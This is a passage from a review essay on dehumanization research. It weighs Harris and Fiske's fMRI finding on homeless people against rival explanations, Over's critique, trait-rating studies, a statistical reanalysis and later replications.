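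The ratings show the same separation. Participants liked puppies slightly more than Americans but put them far lower on the humanity scale. Vaes and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that dehumanization is more than dislike. In the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the research, *In the Brain, Dislike and Dehumanization Are Not the Same Thing*, Bruneau says that programmes to reduce conflict usually try to make groups like each other, which is very difficult, and that it may be easier to get them to see each other as human.

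Bruneau and colleagues found much weaker evidence that dehumanization is distinct from dissimilarity than that it is distinct from dislike. In the left inferior frontal cortex, activity followed humanity ratings only marginally more closely than similarity ratings (p = .086), and in the two parietal areas and the precuneus there was no significant difference. This reading of the 2006 result depends on dehumanization and dissimilarity being distinct.

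It is also unclear what the frontal region does. It was most active when participants rated the humanity of animals, less active for Muslims, Roma and homeless people, and least active for Americans, Europeans and surgeons, though the difference between the two sets of human groups was only marginal (p = .074). Bruneau and colleagues doubt that the activity came from suppressing offensive answers, because participants had no need to be tactful about animals such as rats. They tentatively suggest that the region responds to social rank, since other researchers had found activity nearby when people judged the status of celebrities or looked at people of low financial status. If so, even the activity that tracked humanity ratings may have more to do with social rank than with humanity.

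### People described as animals or machines

Jack, Dawson and Norr (2013), in *Seeing human*, had already looked for brain activity related to dehumanization differently, by comparing two large brain networks. They also distinguished likening people to animals from likening them to machines. The default mode network is more active when people reason about minds, and the task-positive network is more active when they reason about mechanical processes. Activity in one tends to fall as activity in the other rises.

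In one experiment, participants saw photographs, heard short stories about the people in them, and considered how each story made them feel. Case Western Reserve University's *Researchers find way of thinking may enable battle but prevent war crimes* describes some of these stories. One likened a runner to an animal by describing how she forgot her water bottle and drank from a puddle on all fours. Its humanizing counterpart was about a student who refused an easy chance to cheat on a hard test. Another story likened an accountant who spent his days alone with spreadsheets to a machine, and its counterpart was about a basketball player who helped an opponent off the floor. In the other experiment, participants saw pictures of humans, animals and machines without any stories.

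The machine-like descriptions reduced activity in the social network, as Harris and Fiske's theory predicts for people perceived as objects. The animal-like descriptions aroused disgust but did not reduce this activity, and Case Western Reserve University reports that activity was high in both networks. According to Jack and colleagues, the animal-like and humanizing conditions differed mostly in regions for mechanical reasoning. Across both experiments, only one region was consistently more active when participants saw someone or something as human. It was in the medial parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, not in the mPFC.

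These results are hard to reconcile with a simple link between disgust and an inactive social network, because disgust accompanied high activity in that network and indifference accompanied reduced activity. But a story about a thirsty runner who has forgotten her water gives listeners a reason to think about what she wants. A photograph of a homeless man gives viewers no such prompt, so the listeners may have been thinking about people's minds in a way that viewers of a photograph would not.

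In Jack and colleagues' experiments, animals and people who behaved like animals produced extra activity in the left inferior frontal cortex, within about a centimetre of the region where activity tracked humanity ratings in Bruneau and colleagues' study. Jack and colleagues thought this activity might suppress thinking about minds. If so, activity in the social network should have fallen as frontal activity rose. Bruneau and colleagues did not observe this, though they note that the effect might appear in a larger experiment.

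### How well dissimilarity explains the 2006 result

In Bruneau and colleagues' 2018 experiment, participants made deliberate judgments about group names, whereas Harris and Fiske's claim concerns spontaneous responses to people. The experiment therefore cannot refute the claim, and Bruneau and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine spontaneous dehumanization. They suggest that the 2006 scans may show a subtle form of it, in which people overlook the minds of others because they consider them dissimilar. A more radical view is that the ventral mPFC responds to similarity, so its inactivity does not show whether people are thinking about a mind.

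The humanity scale is not a good measure of mind perception either. Participants gave toddlers an average rating of 11.4 and homeless people 15.8. Hardly anyone believes that a toddler has less of an inner life than a homeless adult, or fails to notice what a crying toddler wants. Participants probably rated toddlers low because toddlers are still developing, and they disagreed about toddlers more than about any other group. Vaes and colleagues make a similar point about questionnaires on human traits. Adults rate children as less rational and less educated than other adults, but someone who chooses simpler words for a child is treating the child as a person with a mind. A low score on the humanity scale need not mean that participants denied a group's mind, so an mPFC response that does not follow the scale might still be related to mind perception.

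The similarity explanation also has trouble with the 2018 data. The mPFC cluster did not respond significantly less to Muslims, Roma and homeless people than to Americans, Europeans and surgeons, although this is the kind of difference the similarity explanation would need to account for. One reason may be that Americans scored 15.5 for similarity while no other group reached 10. Surgeons scored 8.1, only slightly higher than homeless people at 6.6. Much of the relationship could therefore come from the contrast between the participants' own nation and everyone else.

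Harris and Fiske's 2011 scans provide a better test. No rating tracked mPFC activity in those scans, at the same .001 threshold at which similarity ratings did in the 2018 study. The left superior temporal sulcus did respond more strongly to people who seemed less similar (t = −4.44). The lack of an mPFC result is evidence against the idea that the region automatically registers how similar a stranger is, but it does not support the idea that the region registers a mind either.

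The 2006 results also don't support the similarity explanation. Middle-class Americans and Olympic athletes should have seemed at least as similar to Princeton students as elderly and disabled people did, yet the peak response to them was smaller. With ten participants, this ranking could easily be due to chance.

Similarity may also matter only when people are already thinking about minds. In an earlier experiment that Mitchell and colleagues describe, ventral activity varied with similarity when participants judged how pleased someone was to be photographed, but not when they judged how symmetrical the person's face was. If the same holds for the 2006 experiment, viewers must have been considering the minds of at least some of the people they saw. And if they considered a homeless man's mind the way people consider dissimilar minds, the dorsal mPFC should have responded. But Harris and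 Fiske found no voxels above threshold anywhere in the mPFC for his group. This is the best argument against the radical view, though a missing response in ten people is weak evidence.

The explanation works better for Harris and Fiske's 2007 finding that the question about food preferences increased mPFC activity. People guessing a stranger's taste in food may well start from their own, and that kind of thinking activates the ventral mPFC. The higher activity could mean that participants had begun comparing the stranger with themselves, and they might have been considering the stranger's mind in other ways all along.

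### Other differences between the photographs

The groups in the 2006 photographs differ in more than how similar they seem to the viewer. Bruneau and colleagues point out that such pictures also differ in setting, familiarity and how likable the people are. A student in a dormitory and a man living on the street appear against different backgrounds, and in this line of research firefighters appeared in their gear and drug addicts with drug paraphernalia. A viewer may spend more time looking at a needle or a pile of belongings than at the person's face, and so less time wondering what the person is thinking. The viewer would then be overlooking a mind, but because of the photograph's composition rather than the group's place in society.

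Familiarity could have a similar effect, since undergraduates may never have spoken to a homeless person. In Harris and Fiske's 2011 questionnaire, the gap between low-low groups and others was more reliable for familiarity (t = −3.36) and similarity (t = −3.53) than for ease of attributing a mind (t = −2.26).

Visual complexity is a more specific concern, because Harris and Fiske's own pretest found that the disgust photographs differed from the others in complexity. A picture that is hard to make out draws attention outwards, and the default mode network, which includes the mPFC, tends to be less active when people concentrate on the outside world. A difference in visual detail could therefore change the mPFC signal even if viewers perceived the people in the same way.

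Bruneau and colleagues avoided these problems by using group names, but their method required asking for the judgments that Harris and Fiske wanted to leave unprompted. Researchers could keep the photographs and control for their content by showing everyone the same man, captioned as homeless for some participants and as a shop owner for others. They could also vary how much he has in common with the viewer. A homeless graduate of the viewer's own university should produce a stronger ventral response than a shop owner from a distant country if the response depends on similarity, and a weaker one if it depends on the stereotype of homeless people.

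## The case that despised groups are still seen as having minds

A person who looks at a photograph of a drug addict and thinks "no self-control" is judging the addict unkindly, but still credits the addict with a mind that has cravings and a will too weak to resist them. Harriet Over, a psychologist at the University of York, argues in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2021) that people often think about despised groups in this way. She accepts that people deny some good qualities to groups they dislike, but doubts that they deny these groups minds, or that denying a mind is what makes people cruel.

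### Schemers, traitors and thieves

Psychologists often illustrate dehumanization with propaganda that calls people rats, lice or cockroaches. Over points out that such propaganda also contains insults that make sense only for human beings. In 1939 the Nazi writer Hermann Esser described Jews as weeds, parasites and worms, and in the same piece as swindlers, thieves and deceivers. A 1944 text from the Nazi Propaganda Office called them parasites and an infection, but also slanderers who wanted to dominate the world. Supposing that some writers dehumanized Jews while others hated them in a different way does not explain this, because both kinds of insult appear in the same texts.

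Over applies the same reasoning to Harris and Fiske. She grants that majorities sometimes pay too little attention to what outgroup members think and feel. But she predicts that people deny outgroups some mental states and attribute others to them, such as spite, cunning and jealousy, rather than seeing them as having less of a mind. Harris and Fiske's example of drug addicts fits this, because people often criticize addicts as greedy and weak-willed. Over also questions whether such a bias should count as dehumanization. People tend to think their own group is less sneaky and ruthless than other groups, and researchers do not call this dehumanizing one's own group.

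If hated groups seem to have hostile minds, thinking about those minds will not protect the groups. A group that seems cunning also seems dangerous, and one that seems responsible for its acts seems to deserve punishment. Defenders of lynching often presented it as justice for the guilty. Over cites experiments by Rai and colleagues in which thinking about a potential victim's mental states increased morally motivated violence. The same researchers found that people who attributed fewer plans and feelings to sweatshop workers were more willing to accept sweatshop labour.

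These findings suggest that overlooking a mind makes some kinds of harm easier but not others. It may help people exploit or neglect someone, as in Harris's example of a mortgage lender who ignores the buyer's coming distress. It explains revenge less well, because revenge requires someone to blame.

Over adds that people love babies and pets even though they don't consider them rational or refined. This is a weaker objection to Harris and Fiske, because parents and dog owners often think about what the baby or dog wants.

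### Cruelty that needs a victim who can feel it

Over builds on the philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom, who had already argued that perpetrators recognize their victims as human. In Over's account, Manne points out that people kill rats but do not make them watch other rats die, force them to simulate sex acts, or kill one in public as a warning to the rest. Abusers do these things to people, which makes sense only if the victims can feel grief, shame and fear. Over also takes from Bloom the point that calling a man a rat is insulting because everyone knows he is not one.

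This is good evidence about torturers, who attend closely to what their victims feel. It is much weaker evidence about officials who send people to their deaths from a distance, or citizens who ignore the killing. Some perpetrators have told interviewers that they did not see their victims as human. In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, a reply to her critics, Over suggests that this may sometimes be an excuse rather than the reason they killed.

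### Human traits, desirable and undesirable

Over and three colleagues tested part of this argument in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics* (Enock, Flavell et al., 2021). They targeted the dual model of dehumanization, which the psychologist Nick Haslam proposed in 2006. According to Haslam, people liken a group to animals by denying it traits that set humans apart from other species, such as civility and rationality. They liken it to machines by denying it warmth, depth and other traits central to human nature. Nearly all these traits are desirable, so a low score could simply mean that participants dislike the group.

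Enock and colleagues first asked 30 people how far 60 traits applied to humans as opposed to other species, robots or angels. On a scale from −50 to 50, "corrupt" (39.0) distinguished humans from other species about as well as "cultured" did (38.3). "Selfish" best distinguished humans from angels.

The researchers then ran seven online experiments with 130 participants each. In three of them, supporters and opponents of Brexit rated how typical such traits were of each side. In two more, right-wing Brexit voters rated UK nationals and immigrants. In the last two, people who had never served a prison sentence rated people with and without criminal convictions.

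Participants attributed desirable traits more to their own group and undesirable traits more to the other. The first experiment used ten good and ten bad traits that set humans apart from other species. Average ratings across all 20 did not differ significantly between the two sides (F(1, 129) = 1.03, p = .313), but the interaction between group and desirability was very large (F(1, 129) = 226.98). On the traits that distinguish humans from angels, nearly all undesirable, participants rated their opponents 44.3 out of 100 and their own side 18.4. The pattern held in the other experiments, except that Brexit voters attributed undesirable traits shared with robots, such as "cold" and "passive", about equally to immigrants and UK nationals. In all seven experiments, participants also openly rated the outgroup as less human on the "Ascent of Man" scale.

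Enock and colleagues found one hint of the effect they rejected. When they pooled two experiments on immigrants and criminals, the gap between ingroup and outgroup depended on whether traits were uniquely human or shared with animals (F(1, 258) = 10.68), and was more reliable for uniquely human traits. They discounted this because the ingroup scored higher on both kinds of trait. Desirability had a much larger effect (F(1, 258) = 124.17).

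In *Dehumanization after all* (2023), Vaes objected that people differ over which traits are human, so ratings from a separate sample may hide the bias. In two studies with 127 UK residents each, Vaes had the same participants rate all 60 traits on how human and desirable they were, and on how typical they were of UK nationals and of immigrants. Vaes then calculated the correlation between each participant's typicality and humanness ratings for each group, holding desirability constant. When participants compared humans with other species, the correlation averaged .08 for UK nationals and −.03 for immigrants (p < .001). When they compared humans with robots, it averaged .04 for UK nationals and almost zero for immigrants (p = .03).

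A small bias can therefore remain after controlling for desirability. But Vaes's participants described immigrants more favourably than UK nationals, and the bias was stronger for negative traits. Vaes suggests that people excuse their own group's faults as "only human". Making such allowances is very different from failing to see that outsiders have minds.

Researchers have had a similar dispute about infrahumanization. People attribute less guilt to outgroups, and supporters of the theory took this as evidence that the bias extends to negative emotions. But Over argues that guilt, though unpleasant to feel, makes people behave better, so denying it to a group is still a way of thinking badly of it. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* (Bunce and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in earlier studies, where the uniquely human emotions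 tended to be more prosocial than the emotions shared with other species.

Research on harm has the same problem. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* describes six experiments. The series began by reproducing an earlier result, in which participants who attributed fewer human traits to criminals endorsed harsher punishments. The researchers concluded that attributing undesirable traits to criminals, not denying them human ones, predicted the punishments.

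Defenders of dehumanization research say that Over misrepresents it. In *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) say she attacks a straw man, because no psychological theory holds that people deny a group's humanity altogether. In *Commentary on Over (2021)*, Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021) agree that she attacks an exaggerated version of the research, but think she raises questions the field needs to answer.

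### Affirming a mind and overlooking one

Much of this evidence comes from asking people about a group, whereas Harris and Fiske's claim is about what people think spontaneously. People can fail to think of someone's mind spontaneously and still affirm it when asked, so ratings of how jealous criminals are do not count against the claim. This limits Vaes's results as much as those of Enock and colleagues, who leave open how their findings bear on the claim.

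Researchers also can't assume that a result about traits or emotions holds for mental states. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* mentions a study in which participants openly rated people with physical disabilities as less human and attributed fewer mental states to them, but not fewer human emotions.

The evidence from humiliation and propaganda counts against the last step of Harris and Fiske's argument, the link to atrocities, because these perpetrators evidently saw their victims as having minds. It does not show how people see a homeless man they walk past.

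Over's remark about addicts bears more directly on the claim. If someone sees an addict and immediately thinks "greedy", that is spontaneous mind perception. Harris and Fiske found in 2011 that students used fewer mental-state verbs for low-low people, but this does not rule out such judgments. "Greedy" and "selfish" are adjectives, and the students used about as many adjectives for these people as for others. Researchers could collect the same free descriptions and count every word that refers to a motive or feeling, hostile or kind. If the total were no lower for the homeless woman, Harris and Fiske would lose their most direct evidence. Over's reply to her critics proposes tests of three other theories of dehumanization, but not of this one.

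Vaes and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which McLoughlin and Over herself reported that young children are more likely to attribute mental states spontaneously to members of their own group. This is evidence of a general bias towards one's own group, not of a special failure to consider the minds of the lowest-ranked groups.

### Words of feeling and words of agency

Propaganda is another sample of language that researchers did not prompt. Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, counted mental-state words in passages about Jews from 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda, dating from November 1927 to April 1945. They separated words of feeling, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", from words of agency, such as "plan" and "think". They reasoned that if denying a mind makes killing easier, such words should have become rarer before the Holocaust, which they date from July 1941, and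 that there should be no consistent trend if it matters little.

For the months with at least 100 words of text, they fitted the equation

share of words = b₀ + b₁ × time + b₂ × onset + b₃ × time since onset,

where "onset" is 0 before July 1941 and 1 from then on. Here b₁ is the trend before the Holocaust, b₂ is any sudden change when it began, and b₃ is the change in trend afterwards. They repeated the analysis on passages from the same propaganda that did not refer to Jews.

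| Type of word | Trend before July 1941 | Sudden change | Change in trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling, passages about Jews | Fell (p = .032) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Agency, passages about Jews | Flat (p = .23) | Rose (p = .04) | Upward, marginal (p = .064) |
| Feeling, other passages | Rose (p < .001) | Not significant | Downward (p = .03) |
| Agency, other passages | Rose (p < .001) | Rose (p = .036) | Downward (p = .008) |

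The decline in words about feeling fits the idea that people deny a victim's mind before they kill. The words about agency fit Over's account better, because propagandists kept describing Jews as people who think and plan. After July 1941, words such as "plans" and "evil" became more common. Landry and colleagues suggest that propagandists demonized Jews as both intelligent and malevolent, either to justify the killing or because Jews seemed a greater threat as the war went badly.

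The sudden rise in agency words was almost as large in the other passages (0.45, compared with 0.47), so it may reflect a general change in wartime language. The earlier decline in words of feeling was specific to passages about Jews, and negative emotion words showed no similar trend. But only 58 of the 210 months had enough text, and a much larger share of months was missing before July 1941 (81 per cent) than after it (44 per cent). Landry and colleagues call their results suggestive. A word count also cannot show whose feelings a word describes, so "hatred" in a passage about Jews may be the writer's own.

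The Nazis portrayed Jews as plotting to rule the world, and so as cold but competent. That puts them in the envy quadrant rather than the low-low one, and Harris and Fiske expect viewers to consider the minds of envied groups. The agency words fit that expectation. The decline in words for feeling suggests that people may ignore a group's capacity to feel while dwelling on its capacity to plan and act.

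### Noticing a mind before denying it

The two-stage account in Vaes and colleagues' 2026 review offers an answer to Manne. If people first detect a mind and then attribute thoughts and feelings to it by degrees, a propagandist must notice that his targets are human before he can deny it, and he can deny it partially, crediting them with cunning while still dehumanizing them. But such a theory is harder to refute. Over has asked dehumanization researchers to specify what would falsify their theories, and a theory in which people can dehumanize a group while granting it some mental capacities needs a way to measure how much they deny it.

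Vaes and colleagues take this measure from the brain's electrical response to a doll-like figure among pictures of people. Before the experiments on outgroup faces, researchers had used the method to study sexual objectification. Participants saw a series of scantily dressed women or men, with an occasional avatar made from the same pictures. The avatar produced a smaller increase in the late signal when it appeared among pictures of women than among pictures of men, which suggests that participants saw less difference between it and the women. When the women and men in the pictures were not objectified, the avatars stood out equally. In the later experiments with faces, the effect correlated with an indirect behavioural measure of mind attribution, which supports Vaes and colleagues' interpretation.

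Participants in these experiments did not have to say what anyone was thinking, so the results bear more directly on Harris and Fiske's claim than trait ratings do. But in the experiments with faces, participants had to classify each face as a human or an avatar, which draws attention to the difference under study. A smaller signal shows only that the doll stood out less, which could also happen if viewers looked less closely at outgroup faces without denying anyone a mind.

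People copy others' facial expressions automatically, without having to make a judgment. Vaes and colleagues report that people mimic sexualized women less than fully dressed women. However, people also mimic others less when they dislike them, so weaker mimicry need not mean that they have overlooked a mind.

Experiments with children help to separate dehumanization from dislike. Researchers divided three- to six-year-olds into arbitrary groups, and only children with some understanding of false beliefs rated the other group as less human than their own. Children who did not yet have this understanding already liked the other group less. This fits the view that people must be able to reason about minds before they can deny that someone has one. However, the children were making explicit judgments with pictures, so the findings do not show what they would have thought unprompted.

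Among studies using these less direct methods, research on alleged criminals comes closest to testing a low-low group. Turning an image upside down usually impairs recognition of faces much more than recognition of objects. Vaes and colleagues report that inversion did not impair recognition of faces that participants believed belonged to criminals, as if participants had processed them like objects. Over and Cook (2022) criticize the theory behind this research in *Perceptual Dehumanization Theory*.

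## Whether the missing brain response is real

Most rival explanations of Harris and Fiske's 2006 result are based on the premise that photographs of homeless people and drug addicts did not activate the mPFC. The paper's statistics make this doubtful. These photographs seem to have raised activity there, though less than the other photographs did, and the published figures do not establish how reliable the difference was. Later experiments provide some evidence that the response to homeless people is weaker, but not that it is absent.

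### A response just below the threshold

Harris and Fiske measured the response to all four kinds of photograph in two sets of voxels. The first was the 14 voxels that had passed the threshold for the pride, envy and pity groups alike. The second was the 432 voxels that had passed it for at least one of those three, and all but five of these voxels had responded to the envied groups. They report the highest t value in each set for each kind of photograph.

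| Photographs | Highest t in the 14 shared voxels | Highest t in all 432 voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Pride groups | 3.96 | 4.03 |
| Envy groups | 4.27 | 4.89 |
| Pity groups | 3.55 | 4.39 |
| Disgust groups | 2.79 | 3.06 |

With ten participants, a two-sided test at .01 requires a t of 3.25. The best voxel for homeless people and drug addicts reached 3.06, so the response reported as "no significant activity" fell short by 0.19. Its p-value is about .014, and the best shared voxel's is about .021. Both would pass at .05, the threshold Harris and Fiske used when selecting the photographs. The 3.06 would also pass a one-sided test at .01, which looks only for increases and requires a t of 2.82.

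A strict threshold reduces false claims of activity but makes it easier to claim inactivity. A confidence interval better shows which response sizes are compatible with the data. For a t of 3.06, the 95 per cent interval excludes zero, running from 0.8 to 5.3 standard errors above it. This somewhat overstates the evidence for a response, because 3.06 is the highest of 432 values. Chance is less likely to produce a high maximum among 14 voxels, especially since Harris and Fiske had smoothed the images, which blends each voxel with its neighbours. The highest t among the 14 was still 2.79.

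In the experiment on objects, Harris and Fiske counted the response to a stack of money and a sports car, which had a t of 3.13, as real activation. That experiment had twelve participants, which lowers the threshold to 3.11, so the response passed by 0.02. Dividing t by the square root of the number of participants gives the size of a response relative to how much it varies between people. The result is 0.90 for the money and the car, and 0.97 for the homeless people and drug addicts. The two figures come from slightly different voxels, so the comparison is rough. But Harris and Fiske took the response to the objects as a sign that participants were thinking of an owner, and took a response of about the same size to people as a sign that participants were not thinking of a person.

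The paper also gives each response an effect size called partial eta squared, which is the share of the relevant variation that the response accounts for. The values for the disgust groups are .30 and .34. All eight published values fit the formula

partial eta squared = t² ÷ (t² + 18),

which would suit two separate groups of ten people. For a single group of ten, the last number should be 9, and the values for the disgust groups become .46 and .51. The correction raises the other quadrants as well, to between .58 and .73, so the disgust groups still come last. But psychologists usually call anything above .14 a large effect. Even allowing for the choice of the best voxel, these figures are hard to describe as silence.

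### A gap between two results is not a test

Harris and Fiske's argument depends on three quadrants passing the threshold and one not passing it. This does not show that the disgust groups differed from the others, which would require a direct test of the difference. Two responses can fall on opposite sides of a threshold and still be almost the same, like exam scores of 49 and 51 when the pass mark is 50.

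The nearest quadrant is the one that matters most. If only low-low groups fail to engage the mPFC, then homeless people and drug addicts must produce a smaller response than elderly and disabled people, not just a smaller response than the rich. The published t values don't settle this, but they show what it would take. If the two responses vary equally between people, then

t for the difference = (t₁ − t₂) ÷ √(2 × (1 − r)),

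where r is the correlation between the two responses across participants. In the larger set of voxels, t₁ is 4.39 for the pity groups and t₂ is 3.06 for the disgust groups, a gap of 1.33. With a correlation of .5, the difference has a t of only 1.33, far from significant. It passes at .05 if the correlation is at least .83, and at .01 if it is at least .92.

Correlations that high are possible because Harris and Fiske subtracted the same resting signal from both conditions, and because people with a strong signal for one kind of photograph tend to have a strong signal for another. The highest values may also come from different voxels, which the formula doesn't account for. So the difference may or may not have been significant.

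### What the direct comparison found

Harris and Fiske did compare each quadrant with the average of the other three, but their account of the result is confusing. In the main text, they report that this comparison revealed no mPFC activity above threshold for the disgust groups, which on its own could mean that the groups did not differ. But in a footnote, they report that the comparison was significant for both the disgust and pity groups. Both statements can be true if no voxels responded *more* to these groups than to the rest, but some responded *less*.

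An earlier manuscript of the paper supports this reading. In it, Harris and Fiske say that elderly and disabled people produced less activity than the pride and envy groups, and they call the pattern for the low-low groups "relative deactivation". But neither version gives a t value, location or voxel count for the comparison, so readers cannot tell how large or reliable the difference was.

If both quadrants did fall below the average of the others, the comparison does not single out the low-low groups. Suppose the responses were 10 for pride, 10 for envy, 4 for pity and 2 for disgust. Disgust would be 6 below the average of the other three, and pity would be about 3.3 below the average of its other three. Both differences could be significant even if the difference between pity and disgust was noise. The clearest division would then be between groups that seem competent and groups that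 do not.

Harris and Fiske therefore also relied on the comparison with the fixation cross, so the whole case for a special low-low response depends on the best voxel having missed the threshold by 0.19. The highest t for the pride groups differs by more than that within the paper, at 3.48 in the main analysis and 4.03 in the selected voxels. Harris and Fiske do not explain why, although the figures for envy and pity match almost exactly.

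The number of photographs of the eight groups that participants saw also differs between the two versions, with 60 in the manuscript and 48 in the published paper. Both versions describe six runs of ten photographs, each shown once, so the other twelve may have been fillers. The t values are identical in both.

### How choosing voxels can create a difference

The voxel selection also biases the results in favour of three of the quadrants over the fourth. Every measured response includes some noise. When researchers keep only the voxels that passed a threshold for certain conditions, they tend to keep those in which noise raised the response, so their estimates for those conditions are too high. Estimates for a condition that wasn't used in the selection are not inflated in this way. Neuroscientists call this circular analysis, because researchers use the same data to select the voxels and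 to measure the result.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose all four quadrants produce the same true response, with t values that scatter around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, which is on the low side for ten people. If researchers select only voxels where pride, envy and pity each exceed 3.25, t will average about 4 for those three quadrants and about 3 for the disgust groups. The real t values in the shared voxels average 3.93 for the three selected quadrants and 2.79 for the disgust groups.

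The 2006 difference could still be real, because a real difference would look the same as one produced by selection. The example also exaggerates the bias, since it treats the noise in the four quadrants as unrelated. In practice, some of the noise affects all four, so the disgust groups would share part of the boost. But the bias is large enough that the ranking in the table cannot count as separate evidence that the disgust groups produced the smallest response.

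Delplanque and Van Overwalle acknowledge the same limitation in their 2026 experiment. They say that tests on regions chosen from the same data are not independent of the choice, and they use such tests only to describe the shape of a result. Researchers can avoid the problem by taking the region from an earlier study, or by choosing it with half the data and measuring the response in the other half.

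### What ten people can and cannot show

Harris and Fiske say their design makes up for the small number of participants because everyone saw every kind of photograph. This helps because each person serves as their own comparison, which cancels out stable differences between people. Showing twelve photographs from each quadrant also reduces the noise in each person's average. But people still differ in how strongly they respond to one group compared with another, and reducing the error this causes requires more people rather than more photographs.

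Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that exists. With ten people and a threshold of .01, a test has 80 per cent power only if the average response is about 1.3 times its standard deviation across people. Power falls to about 30 per cent for a response of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large, and to about 10 per cent for a medium response of 0.5. An experiment this size would therefore usually miss a medium response, so failing to detect one is weak evidence that it was absent.

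Low power also makes statistically significant effects look larger than they are, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance. The responses to the pride, envy and pity groups may be smaller in the wider population than in these ten students.

Chance alone still does not explain the 2006 pattern well. Harris and Fiske predicted which quadrant would fail. If all four had the same probability *p* of passing, and passed or failed independently, the chance that pride, envy and pity would pass and disgust would fail is *p*³ × (1 − *p*), which is at most about 10.5 per cent, when *p* is .75. Shared noise would make the pattern even rarer, because the quadrants would tend to pass or fail together. The result is therefore evidence for some real difference between the disgust photographs and the rest, but coincidences of up to one in ten are common enough that the finding needs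 replication.

### Follow-ups from the original laboratory

A direct replication repeats an experiment as closely as possible with new participants, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea in a different way. Harris and Fiske's 2007 experiment on age and food preferences was a successful conceptual replication. But the same researchers ran both experiments, so anything unusual about the photographs they chose could have affected both results.

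Their other scans provide less support. The 2007 experiment with positive and negative people did not separate the four quadrants. The 2011 scan used photographs of people from all four, but its analysis related brain activity to ratings, so it could not confirm the original difference between quadrants.

### Homeless people and strangers in the same pose

The best independent evidence comes from *An fMRI investigation of the effects of culture on evaluations* (Krendl, 2015). Krendl scanned 17 White American students and 17 Chinese students who had been in the United States for less than a year. The students saw photographs of people for two seconds each and pressed a button to say whether they liked or disliked the person. Sixty photographs showed homeless people, half of them Chinese and half White. Forty showed other people matched to them as closely as possible in posture and location,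 so many were also slouching or lying down outdoors.

Krendl measured activity around the place where the response to the pride groups had peaked in 2006, and found that it was lower for homeless people than for the matched strangers (t(33) = 3.36, p = .002). This result has two advantages over the original. The location came from an earlier study, which reduces the risk of circular analysis, and the matching makes it less likely that the background or the person's posture caused the difference.

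Krendl's choice of region may not have been fully independent of her data. She describes the region as all significant voxels within 8 millimetres of the 2006 peak. If she means voxels that were significant in her own comparison of homeless people with controls, she chose them partly using the same data she then tested. A separate whole-brain search for differences common to Americans and Chinese found none in the ventral mPFC.

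Krendl's statistics do not support her conclusion that the 2006 result held for the Americans but did not extend to the Chinese students. The difference did not vary significantly between Americans and Chinese (F(1, 32) = 1.15, p = .29), as she notes when advising caution. Finding an effect in one sample but not in another does not show that the two differ, and the same problem affects Harris and Fiske's comparison of quadrants. Krendl's whole-brain table does list a cluster of 27 voxels in which Americans showed a larger difference, although she writes that there was no such difference in the ventral mPFC. That cluster is more than two centimetres from the 2006 peak.

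The experiment supports a smaller response to homeless people but does not show that the response was absent, because Krendl does not report a test of whether their photographs raised activity above the resting level. It also does not show that the smaller response is specific to low-low groups. Krendl also showed photographs of older adults, but she compared them with young adults and not with homeless people at the 2006 peak. Overall, participants said they liked far fewer of the homeless people (about 24 per cent) than of the matched strangers (86 per cent). Those who disliked homeless people more did not show a reliably larger gap in ventral mPFC activity (r = −.23, p = .19), but 34 people are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

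The 2006 experiment could also easily have missed a difference like Krendl's. A t of 3.36 in 34 people corresponds to a difference of about 0.58 standard deviations. If that estimate is accurate, an experiment with ten people would detect such a difference at the .01 threshold only about one time in seven.

### When disgust comes with more activity

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Does context matter in evaluations of stigmatized individuals?*, Krendl, Moran and Ambady showed 16 adults photographs of homeless people only. Before each photograph, participants read how the person had become homeless. Some had caused their own homelessness, for example by embezzling money, and others had been laid off. The researchers varied which story went with which photograph, so differences between the pictures could not explain the results.

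Parts of the mPFC, including a ventral part, were more active when participants looked at people who were responsible for their homelessness. A separate group of students reported much more disgust toward these people (an average of 4.53 versus 1.26) and less pity (2.85 versus 5.72). In this experiment, the people who aroused more disgust also produced more mPFC activity. Krendl and colleagues suggest that participants were thinking about intentions, which a story about embezzlement would prompt.

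This study is not a replication of the 2006 experiment, because it had no other groups for comparison and asked participants to form an impression using the story. Its result is compatible with Harris and Fiske's view that people think about a homeless person's mind when they have a reason to, but it counts against the idea that disgust alone keeps mPFC activity low.

According to Krendl and colleagues, the questions about preferences in Harris and Fiske's 2007 experiment increased activity in the dorsal mPFC, the part that Mitchell and colleagues linked to thinking about dissimilar others. The response that seemed to be missing in the 2006 study was in a lower part of the mPFC, so the questions may have engaged a different area without restoring that response.

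### The in-group against everyone else

Dricu, Schüpbach and colleagues (2020), in *Group membership dictates the neural correlates of social optimism biases*, scanned 45 people in Switzerland, several times as many as Harris and Fiske. The study used one fictional character for each quadrant: a student, who represented the participants' own group, an elderly person, a businessperson and an alcoholic. Participants estimated how likely good and bad events were to happen to each character. They expected more good events than bad for everyone except the alcoholic, for whom they expected the reverse.

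The ventral mPFC was more active for the student than for each of the other three characters. The peak was less than a centimetre from where Harris and Fiske had found responses to the pride and envy groups. Here the clearest division was between the participants' own group and everyone else, not between the alcoholic and everyone else. *The Social Neuroscience of Prejudice* (Amodio and Cikara, 2021) describes earlier scans in which the ventral mPFC was also more engaged when people categorized members of their own group than when they categorized outsiders.

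The alcoholic produced more activity than the elderly person and the businessperson in the dorsal mPFC and the anterior insula. The insula result agrees with Harris and Fiske's, and Krendl also found more insula activity for homeless people than for her controls. The dorsal mPFC result is the opposite of what we would expect from a general lack of mPFC activity.

Dricu and colleagues used a different task from Harris and Fiske's. Estimating someone's future requires participants to consider that person's life, which may lead them to think about the person's mind. The study therefore cannot refute a claim about spontaneous mind perception. Its results do go against the original finding that the mPFC responded to most outgroups much as it did to an ingroup. Dricu and colleagues note that other researchers had not replicated this similarity.

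### Research that tests something else

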